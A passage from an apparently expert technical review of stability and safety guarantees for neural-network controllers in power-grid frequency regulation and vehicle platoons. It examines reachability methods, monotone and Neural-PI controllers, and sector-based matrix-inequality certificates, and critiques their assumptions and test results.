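If the frequency deviation is expressed as a fraction of the nominal frequency, its range is ±5 millionths of a hertz on a 50 Hz grid. If it is in radians per second, the range is even smaller. Ordinary deviations are about 0.06 Hz, more than ten thousand times larger. The power ranges are 150 times smaller than the load step. Because the initial states vary so little, the result is close to a single simulation with a narrow margin around it.

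The load step also enters the equations as an exactly known number. The networks receive target values for the states, and in the benchmark these targets depend on the new load. Riverso and Ferrari-Trecate assume that the controller has the new load value as soon as the load changes, and they warn that performance can suffer considerably if this assumption is wrong. In a real grid, a control centre has to infer the imbalance from measurements that arrive every few seconds. The method could probably handle an unknown load by treating it as another uncertain input, but the boxes would be larger.

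The test covers the two-way coupling between grid areas only briefly. A change in area 1 reaches area 2 one step later and can return to area 1 one step after that, so the test's three seconds include only one round trip between neighbours. The coupling is probably also weaker because all four areas lose the same load at once, which should cause less power to flow between them than a loss in one area would. The benchmark's own scenario runs for 100 seconds, and the load changes mostly in one area at a time.

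The split again relies on an approximation. The model holds each neighbour's state constant for a full second, although the governors respond within about a tenth of a second and the turbines within 0.3 to 0.65 seconds. An exact conversion to one-second steps would let a command in one area affect other areas within the same step, which would undo the division into neighbours. Riverso and Ferrari-Trecate tried both conversions with a conventional controller and found almost identical performance, which is reassuring but doesn't bound the error. The boxes also describe the grid only at whole seconds, so the frequency could peak between them. The linear model also replaces the sine in the power-flow equation with a straight line and leaves out the protection relays that made the British event of 2019 worse.

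The benchmark limits each area's angle deviation to 0.1. Gates and colleagues could have used this limit as a safety requirement and checked their boxes against it. A more demanding test would make the same check with starting deviations of a few hundredths of a hertz, an unknown load and a much longer horizon.

The neighbour structure of the split method helps when a grid grows, because a new area changes the size of the one-step problem only for the areas directly connected to it. Its effect on the boxes still spreads to more distant areas with each step. *Plug-and-Play Decentralized Model Predictive Control* (2013) uses the same four-area network to show how conventional controllers can be redesigned when an area joins or leaves.

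### Longer horizons and more vehicles

Computing more steps cannot settle every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system with a ReLU controller, whether it will ever reach a given set of states. This holds even for a trivial physical system and a network with a fixed number of layers, three inputs and three outputs. Proofs that cover unlimited time are still possible for particular systems, as the two-car results show, but a general tool has to restrict the time horizon, accept an inconclusive answer in some cases, or both.

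Computing boxes faster makes it possible to analyze larger platoons. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) write equations for how the lower and upper limits of every state variable move, then simulate them once, without semidefinite programs. For 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, their faster version covers 1.5 seconds of driving in 2.4 seconds of computing. A second version tracks how the command depends on the state, which gives tighter boxes in the platoon test but takes 46 seconds. POLAR, an established tool, needed 4,256 seconds, even though its version of the problem left out the disturbances and the saturation.

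These figures are not a direct improvement on the nine-vehicle test, because Gates and colleagues analyse a neural controller in every vehicle, while Jafarpour and colleagues' platoon has one only in the lead vehicle and the others follow it with a fixed formula. Growing boxes also limit the faster method. It verified the five-second two-car benchmark in 0.4 seconds, but the researchers could not verify several other standard problems because the error built up too far over their long horizons.

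*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) limits that growth by adding redundant variables to the system, such as the sum or difference of two existing ones, and bounding these as well. In the earlier example, the added variable is the speed difference between the two vehicles. Its bound halves at every step, so the bound on the gap error stays below 0.12 metres instead of growing forever. The extra bounds can also tighten the original ones. For example, if two speeds differ by at most 0.01 m/s and one is below 20 m/s, the other must be below 20.01 m/s.

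Gould and colleagues choose the combinations so that adding a variable never loosens the result of tightening a given box. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of original variables but with the fourth power of the number of added ones, so an engineer can't simply add every possible difference in a long platoon. In their platoon example, the vehicles have to reach a target point while avoiding an obstacle, and the method produced useful bounds on the vehicles' positions using some prior knowledge of the system.

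In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) object to forward reachable sets for a different reason. When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the check fails even if the robot always avoids it. Dong and colleagues specifically discuss the work of Gates and colleagues, and find such methods poorly suited to agents trained to avoid collisions. The objection matters less for a platoon in one lane, because a follower has no second route around the vehicle ahead.

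Their alternative works backwards from a collision. For each pair of agents, it computes the relative positions from which the networks could cause a collision in the next step. If all of those positions are already collisions, no safe position leads to a crash, and the pair stays safe as long as the states remain in the range considered. With ten agents, each pair took about 322 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs one after another would take about four hours. This tested computing time, as the researchers had not trained those agents to avoid each other. In a separate test, two agents that imitated a known avoidance rule failed the check, and the method identified the positions from which they might collide.

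In this form, the no-time-limit condition leaves out speed, like the gap-only barrier function in the opening section. It would therefore fail for every platoon controller unless the range of speeds rules out trucks that are already too close and too fast to stop.

Another approach is to choose a set with the right shape and train the network never to leave it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, begin with the reason that a box can't serve. If position $x$ and speed $v$ may both lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then an object at position 1 with speed 1 leaves the box at once, and no force can prevent it. A slanted set removes such corners. With acceleration $u = -2x - 3v$, two combinations of position and speed obey simple equations:

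$$\frac{d}{dt}(2x+v) = -(2x+v), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x+v) = -2(x+v).$$

Both shrink towards zero, so if they start between −0.5 and 0.5, they stay there. For a vehicle, this means the set includes a large gap error only if the gap is already closing again.

Harapanahalli and Coogan put the condition for staying inside the set into the training objective. Checking it takes one evaluation of the bounding equations, whereas earlier methods had to sample the set's whole boundary. Their examples include a platoon, and the method scales to more than 50 state variables. It comes closest to providing a guarantee with no time limit for a network of vehicles, which the nine-vehicle test lacks. But the proof assumes that the neural network updates its command continuously, so a controller that updates every tenth of a second would need an extra margin.

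General tools have also become faster. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, run reachability on graphics processors for systems with up to 72 dimensions, and they too can use the computed sets during training. Their sets preserve some relations between variables that boxes discard, but they report that error can still accumulate over long horizons. They tested the tool on robots that push objects and on quadrotors. For power grids, no later study appears to extend the four-area test to a longer horizon or a realistic range of starting frequencies.

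## Controllers whose structure guarantees stability

Each check described so far applies to one trained network, so the engineer has to repeat it after retraining. The computation also grows with the number of neurons, vehicles or time steps. An alternative is to build the network so that every choice of weights gives a stable closed loop. Training can then optimize performance without risking stability.

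In 2020, Cui and colleagues used the controller's structure to guarantee stability in primary frequency control. The guarantee requires each inverter's response to increase with the frequency deviation at its own node.

### The energy argument for one machine

For a single machine with no neighbours, the swing equation is $M\dot\omega = p - D\omega - u(\omega)$, where $u$ is the power that the inverter holds back. Suppose first that supply and demand balance, so $p=0$. The energy-like quantity $\tfrac12 M\omega^2$ then changes at the rate

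$$M\omega\dot\omega = -D\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega).$$

If the inverter reduces its power output when the frequency is high and increases it when the frequency is low, $u$ has the same sign as $\omega$. Both terms are then negative, and the deviation decays to zero whatever the shape of $u$.

After a lasting loss of generation or load, $p$ is no longer zero, and the frequency settles at a value $\omega^*$ where $p = D\omega^* + u(\omega^*)$. The same calculation with $\tfrac12 M(\omega-\omega^*)^2$ gives

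$$-D(\omega-\omega^*)^2 - (\omega-\omega^*)\big(u(\omega)-u(\omega^*)\big).$$

The last term is sure to help only if $u$ is larger at higher frequencies. Nobody knows $\omega^*$ in advance, so this must hold for every pair of frequencies, which means $u$ must be monotonically increasing.

Even if $u$ always opposes the frequency deviation, the grid may be able to settle at more than one frequency. Suppose a grid has a surplus of 50 MW and its damping absorbs 100 MW per hertz of deviation. An inverter cuts its output by 50 MW at a deviation of 0.1 Hz, but by only 10 MW from 0.2 Hz upwards. The inverter always opposes the deviation, but the frequency can settle either 0.08 Hz or 0.4 Hz too high, depending on where it started.

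### The energy of a whole grid

With many machines, the lines store energy too, rather like springs between the rotors. Let $\delta_i$ be the phase angle of node $i$ relative to the average of all nodes, write $\delta_{ij}$ for $\delta_i-\delta_j$, and mark resting values with a star. The Lyapunov function is

$$V = \tfrac12\sum_i M_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2 + W_p + \epsilon W_c,$$

$$W_p = -\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}(\cos\delta_{ij}-\cos\delta_{ij}^*) - \sum_{i,j}B_{ij}\sin\delta_{ij}^*\,(\delta_i-\delta_i^*).$$

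The sum of kinetic terms and $W_p$ is the total energy relative to the resting state. Power that flows along a line only moves energy from one place to another, so those terms cancel in the derivative. With $\epsilon=0$, what remains is

$$\dot V = -\sum_i D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2 - \sum_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\big),$$

which is the one-machine result added up over the nodes.

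This expression is zero whenever all frequencies equal $\omega^*$, even if the angles are still wrong. The extra term $W_c$ multiplies each node's error in outgoing power by its inertia and its frequency error. With a small enough $\epsilon$, this term removes those zeros, and Cui and colleagues obtain $\dot V \le -cV$ for some positive $c$, so the errors shrink exponentially.

The condition on $u_i$ does not depend on inertia, line strength or the layout of the network, so the guarantee holds even if estimates of these are wrong, as long as the swing equations have the right form. Each inverter also needs only its own frequency measurement.

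However, the theorem's region of guaranteed convergence is too large. It includes every state in which connected nodes are less than 90 degrees apart, at any frequencies. But $V$ is only sure to fall while the angles stay below 90 degrees, and the proof doesn't show that they do. For example, a machine with an inertia constant of 4 seconds might send its full rated power to a strong 50 Hz grid over a line with twice that capacity. It rests at 30 degrees. If it runs about 1.2 Hz faster than the grid, it has enough energy to swing past 90 degrees unless damping and control absorb some of it first. The proof is sound for starting states whose energy is below the lowest value at the 90-degree boundary. That should include ordinary disturbances, but not every severe fault.

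### A network that cannot decrease

To enforce the condition, Cui and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer. For positive deviations it computes

$$f(\omega) = \sum_j q_j\max(\omega-b_j,\,0), \qquad 0=b_1\le b_2\le\dots$$

The neurons switch on one after another as $\omega$ rises, and after the $k$-th has switched on, the slope is $q_1+\dots+q_k$. For instance, slopes of 2, 5 and 1 need weights of 2, 3 and −4. Training adjusts the slopes instead of the weights, keeps the slopes non-negative, and obtains the weights by subtraction. A mirrored set of neurons handles negative deviations. Two more ReLUs clip the output to the inverter's limits, and the clipped output still never decreases as $\omega$ rises.

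A network of this kind can approximate, as closely as desired, any bounded, increasing response that passes through zero and has a bounded slope. The construction excludes responses that use the rate of change of frequency or measurements from other nodes. Kamal and colleagues constrain the network's shape less and instead impose a stability condition during training.

### Results on the New England grid

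To differentiate through the swing equations, the researchers treat each of the 200 time steps in a training run as one cell of a recurrent network, where each cell passes its state to the next. The initial angles are within 0.05 radians of zero, and the initial frequency deviations are within 0.1 Hz of zero.

On the 39-node New England model, Cui and colleagues compared the monotone network with two other stable controllers: linear droop with numerically optimised slopes, and the same network trained by trial and error with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't differentiate through the grid equations. Over a range of starting frequencies, the monotone network's average cost was 11.4% lower than that of droop and 5.4% lower than that of the REINFORCE-trained version. Training took 1,080 seconds, compared with 4,206 for REINFORCE.

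The learned controller improves on droop control mostly by using less control effort. When the load at one node rose by 0.05 per unit, the largest frequency deviation was about the same under both controllers, but the learned one used much less power. A grid operator worried about load shedding would therefore gain little from the learned controller in that test, although weighting the training score differently might change this.

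### Adding an integral term

Like droop, the 2020 controller leaves the frequency off nominal after a lasting disturbance. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*, add a term that removes the remaining error. PI stands for proportional-integral, the most common form of industrial controller. Agent $i$ has an output $y_i$, such as its speed or frequency, and a target $\bar y$. Its command is

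$$w_i = g_P(\bar y-y_i) + g_I(s_i), \qquad \dot s_i = \bar y - y_i.$$

The proportional part $g_P$ reacts to the present error. The integral part $g_I$ reacts to the accumulated error $s_i$, which can stop changing only when the output is on target. Both functions are monotone networks instead of the straight lines used in an ordinary PI controller, and each agent can have its own pair.

The proof for one machine takes a few lines. Suppose the load rises by $\ell$, so the frequency deviation obeys $M\dot\omega = -D\omega - \ell + w$, where a positive $w$ now adds power. Let $s^*$ be the accumulated error at which $g_I(s^*)=\ell$, and take

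$$V = \tfrac12M\omega^2 + \int_{s^*}^{s}\big(g_I(z)-\ell\big)\,dz.$$

The integral is positive on either side of $s^*$ because $g_I$ increases. The terms with $g_I$ and $\ell$ cancel in the derivative of $V$, leaving $\dot V = -D\omega^2 + \omega\,g_P(-\omega)$. Since $g_P(-\omega)$ has the opposite sign to $\omega$, $V$ falls whenever the frequency is off target. If the frequency stays on target, $w$ must equal $\ell$, so the integral part supplies the missing power without anyone having to measure it.

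Cui and colleagues extend this to any network whose agents are passive, meaning that an agent's stored energy never rises faster than its input supplies it. They need a strict version. For every resting point there must be a storage function $W_i$ with

$$\dot W_i \le \Delta u_i\,\Delta y_i - \rho_i\,\Delta y_i^2, \qquad \rho_i>0,$$

where $\Delta y_i$ is the output's deviation from its resting value and $\Delta u_i$ is that of the total input, from the controller and the neighbours together. Simple models of generators and vehicles both satisfy this. The forces between neighbours must also increase with the difference in angle or position. In a grid, physics fixes that force as a sine, whereas in a platoon the designer can choose it, so the researchers trained it too. Adding the energies of all agents and connections gives a $V$ that falls whenever any output is off target, and every output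 therefore converges to $\bar y$. All the chosen functions must be strongly increasing, which means that their slopes stay above some positive number everywhere.

In a second version, neighbouring agents exchange their marginal costs, where an agent's marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of control. An agent with a higher marginal cost than its neighbour reduces its contribution, and the neighbour increases its own. Once the system settles, all marginal costs are equal, so the agents hold the target at the lowest total cost.

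In these designs, each command depends only on the agent's own output and its accumulated error. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, allow it to depend on several agents' outputs at once. A function $g$ from vectors to vectors is monotone if

$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\!\top}(a-b)\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } a,b.$$

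The gradient of a convex function always has this property, just as the slope of a bowl-shaped curve rises from left to right. The controller is therefore the gradient of a network that is convex by construction, with positive weights between its hidden layers and smooth convex activations. If only some agents can communicate, the controller is the gradient of a sum of convex networks, one for each group of agents that can communicate.

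### Twenty vehicles

Both Neural-PI papers test their controllers on a line of 20 vehicles. Without control, each vehicle drifts towards its own preferred speed, between 5 and 6 m/s. The controller has to bring all of them to a common speed.

In 2022 Cui and colleagues first trained only the force between neighbours, with no target speed. The vehicles converged to a common speed of about 5.6 m/s, faster than with two formulas from earlier work, a hyperbolic tangent and a cube root. They then added the PI controller with a target of 5.2 m/s. For comparison they trained a linear PI controller and an unconstrained network, both with access to the neighbours' marginal costs. Training converged for every controller, but under the unconstrained network one vehicle's speed became unstable.

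The 2023 test shows more clearly how training can miss instability. Cui and colleagues trained on simulated runs of 6 seconds with a target of 5 m/s. The unconstrained network's training cost was higher than Neural-PI's, but not by enough to cause alarm. In longer simulations, the network looked stable until about 10 seconds, and then the speeds diverged rapidly. The training cost could not reflect this failure because every training run ended before it began. The Neural-PI and linear controllers both reached the target, but the linear one was slower and used much larger commands.

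According to both papers, Neural-PI reduces the cost of the transition to the target by at least 30% compared with the best linear controller. However, it takes longer to train. In the 2023 platoon test, training took 5,232 seconds, compared with 3,567 for the unconstrained network and 1,837 for the linear controller.

### Load steps on the grid

The power-system tests use the New England grid again. Up to three generators, picked at random, see their load jump by up to 100 MW in either direction, and the controllers have to return the frequency to 60 Hz. The training runs last 4 seconds. In 2023 Cui and colleagues varied how many nodes could communicate:

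| Controller | Nodes that communicate | Average training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-PI | all | 4,374 s | reaches 60 Hz, lowest cost |
| Neural-PI | half | 8,035 s | reaches 60 Hz |
| Neural-PI | none | 23,549 s | reaches 60 Hz, more slowly |
| Linear PI | all | 982 s | reaches 60 Hz, more slowly than Neural-PI |
| Unconstrained network | all | 2,194 s | large oscillations |

With less communication, the nodes share the work less efficiently, so holding the frequency at 60 Hz costs more. Training time rises, probably because each separate group needs its own convex network. The unconstrained network needed a much lower learning rate than the others to converge, which the researchers attribute to its instability.

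The load steps also test the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the grid's parameters, because the load is one of them. But the controllers had trained on random loads from the same range, so the simulations are a mild test of the claim and the proof is stronger evidence for it.

### Equal speeds and safe gaps

The theorem for the platoon concerns speed, and vehicles can reach the same speed after they have collided. Consider two vehicles that start 2 metres apart. The front one prefers 5 m/s, the follower prefers 6 m/s and the target is 5.5 m/s. To stay at the target, the front vehicle needs a constant push forwards and the follower an equal push backwards. Part of each push comes from the accumulated speed error, and that error is also a change in position. If the force between the vehicles has slope $c$ and the integral part has slope $k$, the final gap in metres is

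$$2 - \frac{1}{2c+k}.$$

With both slopes at 1, the gap shrinks to 1.67 metres. With both at 0.1, it shrinks to −1.33 metres, which means the vehicles collide. Both controllers satisfy every condition of the theorem and bring both vehicles to 5.5 m/s.

Cui and colleagues added a penalty for distances below 1 when they trained the force between neighbours. The penalty discourages small gaps in the training runs but does not guarantee that other runs will avoid them. The loss they used to train the PI controller has no spacing term.

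The proof also does not determine the final gaps. For each pair of neighbouring vehicles, the gap plus the difference in accumulated errors stays constant, so a slight change in the starting gaps changes the final ones. In 2022 the researchers allowed for this and proved only that the speeds converge. According to the 2023 theorem, the system also returns to the same equilibrium after a small disturbance, but this cannot be true of the gaps in that paper's own platoon example.

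The vehicle model is also unusual because neighbours influence each other in both directions, so a vehicle slows down when the one behind it falls back. This makes the platoon resemble a grid. The energy argument relies on this two-way influence, because the energy that one vehicle gives up must go to its neighbour or into the connection between them. In the usual platoon, each vehicle responds only to traffic ahead, so these energy exchanges do not cancel. Falling total energy also does not guarantee string stability, because a disturbance can still grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

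### The lowest frequency

A guarantee that the frequency converges to 60 Hz does not limit how far it falls first. The 2020 model also leaves out the main cause of a deep dip, which is the lag in the generators' response. A five-second lag caused the dip to 48.63 Hz in the earlier example. Cui and colleagues include the generators' response in the damping $D_i$, which acts immediately, so a single machine's frequency in the model moves directly to its resting value without passing it. Their detailed simulations do include turbines and governors.

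The energy function could provide a limit on frequency deviation, because no machine's kinetic energy can ever exceed the initial value of $V$. Suppose the machine from the 90-degree example is initially idle and its power input jumps by half its rating. With $\epsilon=0$, $V$ then bounds its frequency deviation at about 0.35 Hz. For ten machines, the bound would be rather loose, because the same calculation has to allow for all the energy collecting in one of them. Like the 2020 paper, the Neural-PI papers include the largest deviation only in the training objective of their grid controllers.

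### Line losses, saturation and delay

The energy argument requires lossless lines. A line with resistance loses some of the power sent through it. If the line's conductance is a tenth of its susceptance, about 5% of the power is lost at an angle of 30 degrees. With these losses, the flows no longer cancel in $\dot V$, and the leftover terms can have either sign. The terms are small on high-voltage transmission lines, but microgrid cables often have much more resistance relative to their reactance. The proof is therefore least reliable in microgrids, where inertia is also lowest. Cui and colleagues cite a separate stability analysis by Cui and Zhang for distribution networks with lossy lines.

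The stability proof of the 2020 controller still holds when the controller's output saturates, because a clipped increasing function never decreases and the damping alone makes $V$ fall. But the frequency may settle at an unacceptable level. Suppose a grid loses 5% of its power, the inverters can replace only 3%, and damping supplies 1% of the power for every 1% fall in frequency. The frequency then settles 2% low, at 49 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. This is stable under the theorem, but continental Europe begins to shed load at 49 Hz.

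The stability proof for Neural-PI does not hold under saturation, because it requires a strongly increasing function, which has no upper limit, and every generator's output is limited. If the load requires 120 MW and the generator can deliver only 100 MW, the controller cannot reach its target and the accumulated error grows without bound. Even when the target is reachable, the error can build up while the command is at its limit, and the controller then keeps commanding too much power after the frequency has recovered. Engineers call this windup and have standard remedies, but each remedy changes the controller and so requires a new proof.

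Delay limits how steep a response can be, but the theorems do not include this limit. On a grid with an inertia constant of 2 seconds, no damping and a response that acts 0.1 seconds late, the frequency oscillates with growing amplitude if the response is steeper than a line that reaches full grid capacity at a deviation of 1.6%, or 0.8 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. Sampling has a similar effect, and if the controller measures without delay but updates only every 0.1 seconds, the limiting line reaches full capacity at about 0.6 Hz. Because training adjusts the slopes directly, an engineer could easily cap them, but would again need a proof that the cap is safe for a whole network.

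Engine lag violates the passivity assumption for vehicles. The Neural-PI papers model a vehicle that drifts towards a preferred speed and has no engine lag. If a lag with a time constant of half a second is added, the vehicle is no longer passive, because its speed trails the command by more than a quarter of a cycle when the command varies with a period shorter than about 4.4 seconds. A linear PI controller with a proportional gain of 1 makes this vehicle unstable once its integral gain exceeds 6, even though its proportional and integral functions are both increasing. Cui and colleagues list the assumptions of passivity and noise-free measurements as limitations.

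### Later extensions and hard frequency limits

Monotone networks have become an established technique. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes their use in frequency and voltage control, where the aim is to guarantee stability by design.

Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, explain why monotonicity keeps appearing. They start from the optimisation problem of returning the frequency to nominal at the lowest generation cost. A primal-dual method solves it by adjusting the decisions and the constraint multipliers at the same time. The swing equations already act as one half of this method, so the controller only has to supply the other half. The learned part is a change of variables, $u=f(s)$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, the problem still has a single best solution, and the closed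 loop converges to it.

Their theorem holds for any starting state, with no 90-degree limit, because they replace the sine in the power flow with a straight line. The result therefore doesn't cover a real grid at large angles. The theorem allows more general cost functions than the earlier work, but the controller needs the value of the disturbance. They propose calculating it from the frequency, its rate of change and the controller's own variables, which requires the inertia and damping that the 2020 controller didn't need. The proof also requires $f$ to reach every power level, so $f$ can't saturate.

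On the New England grid, they compared the trained controller with a linear primal-dual one after load steps at five nodes:

| | Learned | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence time | 4.38 s | 7.07 s |
| Largest frequency deviation | 0.1680 | 0.1796 |
| Control cost | 123.3 | 133.8 |

The largest deviation is 6.5% smaller, but this again comes from training and is not a proven bound. Yu and colleagues also guarantee the speed of convergence, but only if a weighted sum of squared errors stays finite over an infinitely long run, which finite training runs cannot establish.

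Monotonicity alone does not guarantee a hard frequency limit. For a single machine without lag, a monotone controller can enforce a limit of 49.2 Hz if it supplies enough power to cover the largest expected shortage by the time the frequency falls to that level. In a network, each node must also cover the power that its neighbours are drawing at that moment, which it cannot determine from its own frequency.

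*Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) deals with this case for a conventional controller. It adds a safety corrector that uses local measurements and messages from neighbouring areas. The paper proves that the closed loop is asymptotically stable and that the frequency stays within its safe range during the transition. The controller also enforces the generators' capacity limits at all times, whereas most earlier methods of its type enforced them only at steady state.

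A monotone network might be able to replace the conventional part. The stability proof would not automatically carry over, because the corrector's changes to the command depend on more than the local frequency. Cui and colleagues cite 2022 work by Yuan, Zhao and Cortés that seeks to guarantee both stability and safety for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

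## A neural controller for microgrid frequency, trained under stability constraints

The controllers of Cui and colleagues are stable because they are monotone. Kamal and colleagues use a more general network that combines four measurements, so they must impose stability during training. Their network controls the extra power from wind turbines in a small diesel-wind grid. It learns by copying an optimiser.

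### The optimiser that the network copies

Both the optimiser and the stability proof use a reduced model of one diesel generator and one wind turbine. Let $\omega$ be the generator's frequency deviation, $m$ its mechanical power, $v$ its valve position, $\ell$ a step in the load and $g$ the turbine's extra power:

$$2H\dot\omega = m-\ell+g, \qquad T_d\,\dot m = v-m, \qquad T_s\,\dot v = -v-\frac{\omega}{R}.$$

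$T_d$ and $T_s$ are the lags of the engine and the governor. The fourth state is the turbine's rotor speed, and $g$ is a linear function of that speed and the command $u$.

For each of many sampled load steps, a linear program finds the commands that keep the frequency above a limit with the least total effort. The program takes the size of the load step as an input, but in operation nobody knows that size in time, so the network has to compute the commands from the four states. The main attraction of the method is that one quick evaluation of the network replaces both the estimate of the disturbance and the optimisation.

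The optimiser comes from an earlier paper on the same type of microgrid, *Robust Trajectory-Constrained Frequency Control for Microgrids Considering Model Linearization Error* (2020). That paper added bounds on the linear model's error and showed in simulation that these bounds were necessary, but Kamal and colleagues' linear program omits them.

### One proof for every function in a sector

The activation functions are the only nonlinear part of this closed loop. Absolute stability theory handles such a part by replacing it with a whole family of functions. A function $\phi$ lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if its graph stays between two lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

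$$\big(\phi(x)-\alpha x\big)\big(\beta x-\phi(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector $[0,1]$. A closed loop is absolutely stable if it is stable for every function in the sector.

Take a system with one state and one neuron, $x^+ = 0.9x + c\,\phi(x)$, where $x^+$ is the next state. Since $\phi(x)=sx$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, which may differ from state to state, the system becomes

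$$x^+ = 0.9x + cs\,x = (0.9+cs)\,x.$$

With $c=-0.5$ the factor lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so the Lyapunov function $x^2$ falls by at least 19% at every step for any $\phi$ in the sector. With $c=-2$ the factor can reach −1.1, in which case $x^2$ grows by 21%, so there is no certificate.

With tanh, the uncertified system is in fact unstable. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so small deviations grow until the state alternates between about 0.4 and −0.4. But the same system is stable with a ReLU. Starting from 1, the state moves to −1.1, where the ReLU outputs zero, and then to −0.99, −0.89 and so on towards zero. The test rejects the ReLU system because the sector also contains $\phi(x)=x$, which makes the system unstable.

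Checking each fixed value of $s$ isn't enough to prove stability when the system has several states. Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it was, but counterexamples later disproved this. The usual remedy is to find one Lyapunov function that decreases over the entire sector.

### From the sector to a matrix inequality

Write $w$ for $\phi(x)$. The sector condition is then $w(x-w)\ge 0$, and for $c=-0.5$

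$$(0.9x-0.5w)^2 - x^2 + 0.9\,w(x-w) = -0.19x^2 - 0.65w^2.$$

The first two terms are the change in $x^2$ over one step. The third can't be negative and the right-hand side can't be positive, so $x^2$ must fall. For $c=-2$, no weight in place of the 0.9 in front of $w(x-w)$ gives such a result. (The reachable-set method for the nine-vehicle platoon also searches for weights on quadratic inequalities.)

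In the microgrid, $x$ is a list of four states, $x^\top Px$ replaces $x^2$, and each neuron has its own weight. The condition now requires a symmetric matrix, with one row for each state and each neuron, to have only negative eigenvalues. If the network is fixed, the matrix entries depend linearly on the unknowns, $P$ and the weights, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality that standard software can solve.

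During training the network is unknown too, so the matrix contains products of unknowns. Kamal and colleagues take their solution from Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*. The idea is easiest to see for a linear controller $u=Kx$ and a system $x^+=Ax+Bu$. With $Q=P^{-1}$ and $L=KQ$, the stability condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & (AQ+BL)^\top\\ AQ+BL & Q\end{bmatrix}\succ 0,$$

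where $\succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues are positive. This is linear in $Q$ and $L$, and $K=LQ^{-1}$ recovers the controller. Yin and colleagues make a similar substitution for a network's weights.

Training then repeats three steps. First, gradient descent adjusts the network to copy the optimiser while staying close to a set of certified matrices. Second, a semidefinite program updates those matrices so that they satisfy the inequality and lie close to the new network. The third step adjusts the penalty on the remaining mismatch between the network and the matrices. The training objective also rewards a larger region of guaranteed convergence, which makes the imitation less accurate. When Yin and colleagues gave that region five times the weight in a car-steering example, the determinant that measures its size rose from 543 to 663, and the network followed its expert less closely.

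When training stops, the network still differs slightly from the certified matrices. Yin and colleagues report final mismatches between 0.08 and 0.17. The proof applies to the matrices, and it also holds for the network only if the inequality has enough slack. An engineer can check this by freezing the network and solving the original inequality for $P$ and the neuron weights. Kamal and colleagues don't report a final mismatch, and the check they describe after training is a simulation.

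### Results in simulation

Kamal and colleagues first tried a linear controller. Trained on a single load step, it kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip, but the frequency then diverged. They then added a Kalman constraint, which requires the controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost, and the response became stable and safe. But the linear controller could no longer reproduce the optimiser's commands when the load steps varied in size. The neural network reproduced them closely, including on data it had not seen in training.

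They take this as proof that a neural network is necessary. It is fair evidence against one linear rule, but the Kalman constraint excludes many stable linear controllers. They also don't compare the network with a monotone controller or with ordinary droop on the turbines.

The detailed tests use a modified version of the IEEE 33-node network, a standard test system, with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The frequency limit is 59.5 Hz. The load steps of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 MW equal 16% to 19% of the combined diesel capacity.

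| Test | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced model, various load steps | not reported | lowest frequency near the limit, sometimes slightly below it |
| 33 nodes, one neural controller | about 59.35 Hz after the 0.75 MW step | about 59.5 Hz after all three steps |
| 33 nodes, two neural controllers | both generators fall below 59.5 Hz | both stay just above 59.5 Hz |

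The frequency stays so close to the limit because the optimiser uses as little turbine power as it can. This saves energy but leaves no margin for imitation errors, which cause the small violations in the reduced model. Kamal and colleagues argue that such brief dips would not normally trigger load-shedding relays, which act only after a delay. Training with a stricter limit, as they suggest, would probably help, but it would not prove that the controller always keeps the frequency within the original limit.

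### No proof of the 59.5 Hz limit

The frequency limit is a constraint in the optimiser, so the optimiser's trajectories satisfy it on the reduced model. The network only imitates those trajectories, and the matrix inequality does not include the limit. The evidence that the detailed microgrid stays within the limit therefore comes only from simulations of three load increases between 0.65 and 0.75 MW. These simulations do not cover other load steps, sudden losses of load or simultaneous faults.

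If the sector is $[0,1]$, no certificate of this kind could prove the limit for the 0.75 MW step. The sector includes the function that is zero everywhere, so anything that holds for the whole sector also holds for a network that never commands any extra power. Without that power, the frequency falls to about 59.35 Hz. The one-neuron example shows how loose a bound for the whole sector can be. With $c=-0.5$ and a disturbance of up to 0.1 at each step, a system with tanh that starts at zero never goes beyond about 0.17, but the best bound for the whole sector is 1.

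A narrower sector helps, but it is valid only for a limited range of inputs, so the proof must also show that the inputs never leave that range. For inputs between −2 and 2, for example, tanh lies in the sector $[0.48,1]$, which excludes the zero function. Yin and colleagues add an inequality that keeps the certified region inside a chosen safe set, where the sector holds. Kamal and colleagues assume such a local sector but don't give its limits, and their training conditions don't include this inequality.

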